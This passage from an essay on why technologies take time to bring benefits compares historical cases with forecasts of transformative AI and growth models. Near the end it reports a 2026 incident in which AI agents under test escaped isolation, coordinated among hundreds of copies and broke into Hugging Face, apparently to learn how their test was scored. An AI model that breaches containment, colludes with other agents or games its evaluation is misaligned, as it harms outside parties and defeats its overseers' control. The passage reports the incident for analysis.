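These results depend on counting ideas as percentage improvements. Suppose a fixed team of plant breeders adds two bushels per acre to the corn yield every year. That is 2 percent growth when the yield is 100 bushels and 1 percent when it is 200. Measured research productivity has halved, although the breeders add as many bushels as before. According to an OECD account of the debate, this choice of metric is central to the dispute. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

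Their measure also combines how well researchers produce ideas with how well those ideas are put to use. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of breeders who develop better seeds that farmers do not buy, so yields stagnate and the breeders look unproductive. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues separate the two steps using 45 years of data on American firms. Patents per unit of research spending rose, but firms' average growth fell after allowing for growth in their patents. A US Census Bureau working paper, *The Rising Returns to R&D*, similarly finds that the returns to research in manufacturing rose sharply between 1976 and 2018. It also concludes that the results of research must have become obsolete faster, probably because rivals overtook them.

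Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas because patent law and companies' legal strategies change. But Asterisk, citing a 2025 version of the study by Fort and colleagues, reports that patents that later inventors built on also became more common per dollar of research, which makes a rise in trivial patents a less likely explanation. The problem then seems to lie between invention and growth. Slow absorption could be the cause, but Asterisk blames weaker competition, which better training inside firms would not fix. It cites evidence that productive firms take market share from less productive ones less readily than they used to.

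Among the seven cases, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas could explain part of the drug industry's decline and part of the productivity slowdown after 1973. According to MIT Sloan's summary of the work by Bloom and colleagues, drug approvals per unit of research effort fell by 3.5 percent a year. At that rate they halve every 20 years, compared with every nine in Eroom's law, so the size of the decline depends heavily on the period and on how researchers measure effort. The difficulty of finding new ideas cannot explain why Hull and Sunderland had different death rates when both could buy the same pipes, or why American-owned businesses in Europe got more out of the same computers than other businesses there did.

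### Missed benefits and oversold technologies

Errors in official statistics probably hid some of the gains from computers. Such errors matter less where researchers counted the outcome directly, as with deaths in towns or exam scores in Peru. Measuring too narrow an outcome, such as drug approvals per dollar, can also hide gains, and prices don't reflect the value of being able to email a stranger.

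It is harder to dismiss the possibility that a technology was simply worse than its supporters claimed. For example, Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* (2025) presents the tractor as a case of slow diffusion because only 4 percent of American farms had one in 1920, almost 30 years after its invention. But early tractors were heavy and unreliable, and many could not work between rows of growing crops. Keeping horses until a better model came along was therefore a reasonable choice rather than a failure to absorb the technology.

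One way to tell the two explanations apart is to check whether the technology worked well under good conditions. Electric motors did, since some factories reported large gains by 1901. So did computerised drug ordering, which cut errors by about half. Peru's laptops largely did not, since even the stronger schools in the first trial saw no improvement in mathematics or language. Poor absorption may have contributed, but overselling explains the evidence at least as well. The 2005 estimate of savings from electronic records is an intermediate case, because the software did some of what RAND described but the leading systems could not exchange records.

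### Measuring capacity before the result

One objection is that people diagnose low absorptive capacity only after a disappointment. Some economists' explanations of success raise a similar problem. Fink and colleagues find that rich countries use old and new technologies equally intensively, and interpret this as a sign of "uniformly strong absorptive capacity". But they measure each country's use relative to the rich-country average. This makes the average zero for every technology on their logarithmic scale, so it could not have differed between old and new technologies, whatever the countries' capacity.

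The objection is no longer convincing when researchers can measure the capacity separately, ideally in advance. The best example from the cases is spending on sewers and waterworks, which is recorded in towns' accounts. This spending probably explains about a third of the decline in urban deaths. That is a substantial share for one measure, but most of the decline had other causes.

The number of information-technology workers nearby also helped predict whether electronic records would cut a hospital's costs. Similarly, Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen assessed how companies managed people separately from how productive they were, and found that those practices explained most of the American advantage with computers. An American takeover also roughly predicted better results, though less reliably if the buyers chose establishments with more room to improve.

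Review capacity is the easiest to measure, and comparing it with the number of submissions shows when a backlog will form. The comparison is less useful for predicting the quality of accepted submissions. The evidence comes from curl and AI conferences, which were already overloaded, so it does not show how often the comparison would have predicted a backlog that never formed.

Some plausible measures of absorptive capacity predicted outcomes badly. Teacher training did not predict pupils' progress in Peru, and more AI expertise did not always help scientists in other fields. A measure seems to work best when it describes the specific thing a technology lacks, such as drains for a crowded town, and worst when it stands for general readiness.

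A country's record with earlier technologies is the broadest measure available in advance of how much it will use a new one. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that countries rank in much the same order in their use of different technologies. A forecaster could therefore guess fairly well which countries will use a new technology most. The ranking is much less useful for predicting when they will adopt it, because adoption lags vary about three times as much between technologies as between countries.

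## What the cases imply for forecasts of transformative AI

A forecast of transformative AI can give a date for when AI will be able to do the work, when people will use it widely, or when wages, health or output will change. For electric motors in American factories, about 35 years passed between the first of these dates and the last. In Peru, pupils soon received working laptops, but their test scores in mathematics and language did not improve.

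### Which date a forecast gives

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) separates the same three dates. Language models drafted this RAND report, and researchers checked it. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting different things.

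Most well-known forecasts are about when AI will be able to do certain things. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, counts AGI as achieved once a system passes a fixed list of tests. This makes the question easy to settle, but Sarma and colleagues note that it sets a lower bar than many definitions of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters with strong records, sets a higher bar in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), where AI would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

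The AI Futures Project, whose researchers wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, models when AI will match the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) puts the doubling time of METR's time horizon at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, a horizon of 16 hours would reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, in 13 to 15 months. The table compares these forecasts with two simulations of income by Jones and Tonetti.

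| Forecast | Latest value | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | August 2028 | A system passes a list of tests |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | October 2032 | A system passes a harder list |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050, if before 2100 | AI outperforms leading professionals |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | 2047, if before 2100 | AI outperforms leading professionals |
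| AI Futures Project | Doubling every 4 to 4.5 months | Length of tasks AI completes half the time |
| Jones and Tonetti, past patterns continue | 2.5% growth by 2075 | Income per person |
| Jones and Tonetti, all machines improve like computers | Infinite income around 2060 | Income per person |

The Metaculus values date from July 2026 and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey from April and May. The survey's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100. The institute's experts gave that a median chance of 80 percent, so their median date would be later without the assumption. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

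The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the choice of forecaster. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that can do every job. In both questions, respondents were asked to consider what would be feasible, not what anyone would adopt. This counts against Sarma and colleagues' view that part of the gap comes from the time deployment takes. Since jobs consist of tasks, most of the 69-year gap probably reflects the difference in wording.

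A government planning for job losses needs to combine any of these capability dates with an estimate of how long employers will take to adopt AI and reorganise around it.

### The slow case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this will take decades in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which also had large effects. They divide the path from a new method to a changed society into four stages:

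1. Invention: researchers develop new methods, such as large language models.
2. Innovation: companies turn the methods into products. A talk by Narayanan, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, gives the example of an AI code editor.
3. Adoption: people and firms decide to use the products and learn what they do well.
4. Diffusion: use spreads, and organisations, laws and social norms change.

A different factor limits the speed of each stage. In innovation, it is often the consequences of mistakes. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve with experience, but safety limited how quickly they could gain it, and the process took more than two decades. Much of the knowledge inside organisations is also unwritten, so developers may have to repeat this slow learning in each industry.

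Testing a product before release doesn't always reveal its faults. The medical software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. This helped the tool identify cases in old records, but on a ward the information was available only after a doctor had recognised the problem. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as the risk that someone will commit a crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

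Later stages depend on people's habits and institutions. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology distinguishes giving people access to AI from getting them to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT's "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on a given day. Some changes also require collective action. Air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not replacing it have become obvious.

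The newsletter adds that AI often speeds up work that was not a bottleneck, because earlier software had already made the easy improvements. Competition can also offset the benefit. If AI lets both sides in a lawsuit write twice as many arguments, each side has more to answer, and the court may reach no better decision.

The historical cases support much of this argument. Electronic records left hospitals' incentives unchanged, and faster screening did not improve drug companies' tests. But the cases don't support a general rule that benefits take decades. Adaptive software helped pupils in Delhi within months, and email filters worked without providers having to change every user's habits.

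Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on adoption is also out of date. They point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. By October 2025 it had 800 million weekly users, so the early slowdown was a poor guide to later growth. In the 2024 data they cite, Americans used generative AI for 0.5 to 3.5 percent of their working hours. By mid-2025 the share was 5.7 percent. They are still right that hours of use matter more than the number of users.

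Their view is hard to test because they decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045. They acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems start developing better AI systems, which is called recursive self-improvement. Another critic, in *AI is not normal technology*, accepts their points about benchmarks and slow diffusion but thinks AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. Both views could be true, since AI could spread slowly and still have that effect.

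### Two simulations of growth

Unlike Narayanan and Kapoor, Jones and Tonetti offer numbers. In their model, people or machines can do each task, and research makes machines better. When a machine becomes cheaper than a person at some task, firms switch to it. This raises output, which pays for more research and leads to more automation. Growth therefore speeds up, but the tasks that people still do limit it.

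The slow simulation assumes that AI continues the pattern of American private business since 1950, when machines improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Growth in income per person then rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed at 2 percent.

The fast simulation assumes that machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means that growth becomes faster than the model can describe. The numbers are still changing, and in a version Jones showed in May 2026, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040.

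Both simulations start in 2020, and growth in the fast one is 4.2 percent from the beginning. The American economy has grown more slowly than that on average since 2020. The fast simulation is therefore more useful for judging how long an explosion would take after a break with the past (about 40 years) than for predicting the year it would happen.

Whether growth eventually explodes depends on how strongly it feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti measure this with a number, Φ, which is roughly

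Φ ≈ [p + x ÷ (1 − σ)] ÷ g

where p is how fast people improve at their tasks, x is how fast the share of tasks done by people shrinks, σ is the elasticity of substitution and g is the initial growth of total output. They set p at 0.5 percent a year, σ at 0.3 and g at 3 percent. With x at 1.7 percent, as in the slow simulation, Φ is about 1. With x at 4 percent, as in the fast one, it is about 2.

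Growth explodes if the value is above 1 and levels off, possibly at a very high rate, if it is below 1. In the slow simulation the value is 0.95, which implies that growth would eventually reach 19 percent a year, but so slowly that it is still below 3 percent in 2100.

The slow simulation is close to the threshold for an explosion, Φ = 1. If the elasticity σ were 0.5 and the other numbers stayed the same, Φ would be 1.3. The explosion would still take about 170 years by the paper's rough formula, 1 ÷ [(Φ − 1) × initial growth per person]. A moderate error in the elasticity could therefore completely change the forecast for the distant future while barely changing it for the next few decades.

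The value of p is also uncertain, because Jones and Tonetti chose it by introspection. They do not know whether some tasks will always require people, so they tried three assumptions. In the slow simulation, all three produce paths that look the same for the next 75 years.

Their claim that infinite software would add only about 2 percent to GDP assumes an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. At their preferred value of 0.3, the gain is 0.9 percent. If all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of GDP, became infinite, the formula gives a gain of about 19 percent at an elasticity of 0.3 and 50 percent at 0.5. At 0.75, output more than triples.

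These calculations assume that machines keep doing the same tasks. Better software could also help firms automate other work, and by Jones and Tonetti's own estimate, most past productivity growth came from extending machines to new tasks. The 2 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast of what AI that writes software will add, though it is a reasonable estimate of what unlimited software would add if nothing else changed.

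Other economists disagree even about the next ten years. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and a reply in which Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.7. Over a decade, AI would raise TFP by less than 1 percent on the first estimate and by about 7 percent on the second.

### The fast case

People had to redesign factories for electric motors and retrain clerks to use computers, but AI may be able to do part of this work itself. It can rewrite old software, draft new procedures, answer employees' questions and test the results. Sarma and colleagues suggest that sufficiently capable systems might speed up their own deployment, and note that companies can distribute software almost instantly over the internet.

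In some of the cases, technology has already supplied what was missing. Adaptive software in India gave each pupil work at the right level, and in mathematics AI can write formal proofs that a computer checks. These examples are encouraging because the missing complement was a kind of information. AI would have done less for Victorian towns, which needed pipes, loans and ratepayers' consent.

Existing firms may not have to change if new ones replace them. Unit drive, for example, spread mostly through new factories. Similarly, a new insurance company could have AI handle most claims from the start, with no old procedures to rewrite. If it charged less, customers could move to it before its competitors finished reorganising.

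This would work best where customers can switch easily and entrants need few permits. A new hospital still needs a building, licensed staff and contracts with insurers, and governments rarely close a school because another is more productive. The weaker competition that Asterisk blames for slow American growth would also hinder this process.

The case for fast change is strongest in AI research itself. AI companies own the computers, write the code and can change their procedures without asking a regulator, so they can adopt new capabilities before anyone else. If AI then improves AI, capabilities could advance quickly even while hospitals and schools hardly change. Anthropic's figures on how much of its AI research Claude leads suggest that this process may have begun, although the figures come from the company itself.

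Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system. A more capable model does not make a disease progress faster, so a trial that has to follow patients for two years still takes two years. However, a better model might choose a more promising drug and so avoid several failed trials.

### Criticisms of the weak-link model

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) finds little in Jones and Tonetti's model that is specific to AI. He proposes five changes to the model, most of which would make its predicted growth faster.

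In the model, new ideas improve machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern, but Coey expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. They probably will, but high rewards help only if whoever removes a bottleneck can collect them. Drug companies invested too little in better disease models because competitors could use the results for free.

Coey also suggests adding a growing stock of "digital workers" who could do tasks that now need people. The model already allows machines to replace people completely at a task, so a digital worker could count as another kind of machine. Adding digital workers to the equations would not show how soon they could take over the remaining tasks, which is an empirical question.

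His objection about AI research is harder to answer. The model combines all ideas into one stock, so it cannot represent AI that speeds up AI research in particular. It also assumes that the relationship between research spending and new ideas will stay the same, though AI might change it by helping scientists find and combine earlier results. The fast simulation allows machines to improve faster but leaves this part of the model unchanged.

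Coey's last criticism concerns people who work with machines on the same task. The model treats the two as substitutes within each task and assumes that people improve by only 0.5 percent a year. At that rate, people would take 37 years to improve by 20 percent, a gain within the range that workplace studies find for tasks done with AI. Jones and Tonetti could reply that a task people share with AI is really several smaller tasks, some of them automated, but that would mean tasks are being automated faster than in their slow simulation. Coey concedes that proposing such changes to the model is much easier than building one that includes them.

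Jones and Tonetti think people will probably keep some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A simpler objection comes from the blog Bayesian Investor, whose author expects AI to exceed human productivity by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks economic growth needs. Energy and other physical limits would then become the weak links. The blogger also expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and the economy to grow by at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

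The reasoning is sound if the robots arrive, because human labour cannot limit output when no important task requires it. But the forecast for robots relies partly on METR's time horizons, which come mainly from software tasks, and on the claim that physical work will follow the same pattern. Self-driving cars are a reason for doubt. Jones notes that they have taken more than 20 years to develop since an American government competition in 2005.

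Bayesian Investor also attributes the slow growth in Jones's forecasts almost entirely to the elasticity rather than the pace of automation. The two simulations contradict this, because they use the same elasticity and differ only in how fast machines improve. This correction supports the blog's main argument that the pace of automation is what matters.

### How much of a delay AI could remove

Suppose a technology takes 20 years to bring its main benefit. Redesigning work takes 12 of those years, and construction, new laws and public consent take the other eight. If AI makes the redesign ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the delay falls to 12 ÷ 10 + 8 = 9.2 years, and speeding up the redesign further could never bring it below eight.

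The 12 and the 8 are invented, and nobody has measured this division for any of the seven cases. The table shows how much depends on this division.

| Years of the 20 that AI can speed up | AI works 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12.0 | 9.2 | 8.0 |
| 16 | 9.3 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 19 | 7.3 | 2.9 | 1.0 |

If AI can speed up only 12 years of a longer project, going from a tenfold speedup to an infinite one saves just 1.2 more years. Extending the tenfold speedup to another four years of the work saves 3.6. Forecasters therefore learn more by asking which steps AI can speed up than by asking how fast it will become.

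The calculation assumes that the steps happen one after another. If redesign and construction happened at the same time, the original delay would be 12 years and AI could reduce it only to eight. AI could also help indirectly with the slow steps, for example by designing buildings that take less time to construct. But it could delay public consent if people distrust the AI system used to seek it.

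### Why harm may come before the benefits

Jones warns that weak links may delay AI's benefits while bringing its risks forward, because firms have to improve nearly every task to gain most of the benefits, but an attacker has to break only one. He names the financial system and a virology laboratory as possible targets.

In the weak-link formula with an elasticity of 0.5, infinite software raises output by 2 percent. Cutting software to a tenth of its present amount lowers output by 15 percent, to 1 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02 × 10) = 0.85 times the old level. Fast repair can offset much of this asymmetry, because the total loss also depends on how long the damage lasts. If engineers restored all the software within a week, the country would lose about 0.3 percent of a year's output.

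The historical cases support the claim that harm comes first better than they support Jones's explanation for it. Spammers exploited email long before providers could contain them, and doctors could use electronic records to bill more without any redesign of their work. But spam does not fit Jones's explanation, because it did not break a link that everything else depended on. Electric motors brought no comparable early harm, and penicillin saved many lives before resistant bacteria spread widely. In these cases, harm came first mainly when someone could profit from it without anyone else's cooperation.

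An attack in July 2026 is closer to what Jones describes. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test's scoring worked.

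The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents did their damage while OpenAI was still testing them, so no hospital, bank or school had to adopt them first. This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI. It is weaker evidence for Jones's prediction of very costly damage, because nothing so far suggests a loss large enough to affect national output. OpenAI later paused some of its training for two weeks, so an early harm can also postpone benefits.

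If AI could cause harm decades before it brings most of its benefit, productivity statistics would be a poor guide to when to prepare. In his May 2026 talk, Jones estimated what safety is worth using the value that American regulators place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones acknowledges that the estimate leaves out how much the spending would reduce the risk. It therefore gives only the value of eliminating the risk completely. He thinks $100 billion a year, a third of one percent of American GDP, would be easy to justify.

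### Views of history behind the forecasts

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who disagree about transformative AI often disagree about history more than about technology. It divides them into transformationalists and skeptics. Strong transformationalists consider radical change inevitable, while weak ones consider it likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range predictions but expect slower progress, whereas strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully predict technology so far ahead.

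Fisher and Severini trace the disagreement to beliefs about whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead people can predict, and whether technology improves exponentially. Long-range forecasts have been both too high and too low. In the 1900s the American historian Henry Adams concluded from the growth of coal production that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A century later the forecaster Theodore Modis, who expects growth to level off, fitted a curve to internet use and predicted a ceiling of about 72 percent. About 92 percent of Americans now use the internet.

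Surveys of experts have the same problem. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom rejected earlier arguments from exponential trends and relied on surveys of AI researchers instead. Fisher and Severini suspect that many of those researchers had already absorbed the same view of history. People who expect AGI may also be more willing to answer a survey about it.

A forecast based on historical cases depends on which case the forecaster chooses. A forecaster who compares AI with electric motors will expect a delay of decades, while one who compares it with Covid vaccines may expect a year. The comparison is more useful if the forecaster first identifies what AI lacks in a particular industry, then looks for earlier technologies that lacked the same thing.

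People can check old predictions, so Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that none of these questions can have a scientific answer. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, now of the AI Futures Project, described how he expected AI to develop up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor judge that his technical predictions were remarkably accurate but that his predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. One forecaster's record is weak evidence, but it suggests that someone can be good at predicting capability but not outcomes.

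### Estimating bottlenecks one technology at a time

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes to replace some of these general arguments with engineering estimates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, considers it plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. It is less sure that a large number of excellent AI workers could then produce advanced technologies within a year or two. Its proposal has three steps:

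1. Choose a technology and define it precisely.
2. State what the AI can do, how many copies are running, how fast they work, and which machines they control.
3. Estimate how long they would need to develop the technology, or what resources they would use.

Researchers would then change the assumptions to see which ones matter. Epoch AI knows of only one public example, by Damon Binder. He designed a simple solar power system for an economy with plentiful robot labour and found that its capacity could double within weeks.

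Engineering estimates of this kind have sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before a rocket first reached it. But Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples. Such estimates also show only that something is possible, not when anyone will do it or who will pay for it.

Most of the seven cases had obstacles that an engineering estimate would leave out. An engineer in 1845 could have calculated correctly that Manchester could afford sewers and still been wrong by decades about when it would build enough of them. An estimate for a new medicine would have to include how long patients take to respond, whether early tests predict those responses, and whether anyone has a reason to pay for better tests. Adding these questions to Epoch AI's three steps would make the method useful for ordinary technologies as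 well as futuristic ones.

### What a forecaster should state

A useful forecast names an outcome, a place and a date. "AGI by 2032" does not tell a hospital manager what to prepare for, whereas "AI will halve the time American doctors spend on records by 2032" does. The forecaster should then state:

- what is likely to remain scarce, and how anyone could measure it before the result is known
- who has to supply it, and whether they have the money, the authority and a reason to do so
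- which steps AI could speed up, and which depend on construction, law, consent or waiting for results
- how likely it is that all the conditions will be met
- a separate date for serious harm, which may need fewer people to cooperate.

RAND's 2005 estimate of potential savings from health records came to be treated as a prediction because it gave no probability. Sarma and colleagues also recommend forecasts that depend on a decision. For example, an estimate of how much sooner patients would benefit if Medicare changed its payment rules is more useful to Congress than a single predicted date.

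The table lists observations that would help to decide between the slow and fast cases over the next few years.

| What to watch | Favours the slow case | Favours the fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity in industries that use AI heavily | Its lead over other industries stays the same | Its lead widens every year |
| Software | Code keeps growing much faster than releases and downloads | Releases and downloads catch up |
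| Robots | They work mainly in prepared sites in 2030 | They do unfamiliar jobs in ordinary buildings by then |
| AI research | Long projects still need frequent human help | Progress speeds up while people do less of the work |
| New firms built around AI | They grow mainly in software and marketing | They also win customers in health care, insurance and construction |
| AI's share of national income | It falls as AI gets cheaper | It keeps rising as AI gets cheaper |

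Interpreting the income share requires several years of data, because the share going to computers also rose in the late 1990s before it fell. The productivity comparison can mislead too, since firms that are still reorganising may look less productive than they are.

Higher benchmark scores would not help much, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that capabilities may improve quickly. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering long timelines if AI can independently complete software projects lasting several weeks or automates more than half of AI research. Either result would be strong evidence about capability, but showing that absorption had also sped up would require the same systems to shorten a delay outside the AI companies, such as the time between when a clinic buys new software and when its patients first measurably benefit.
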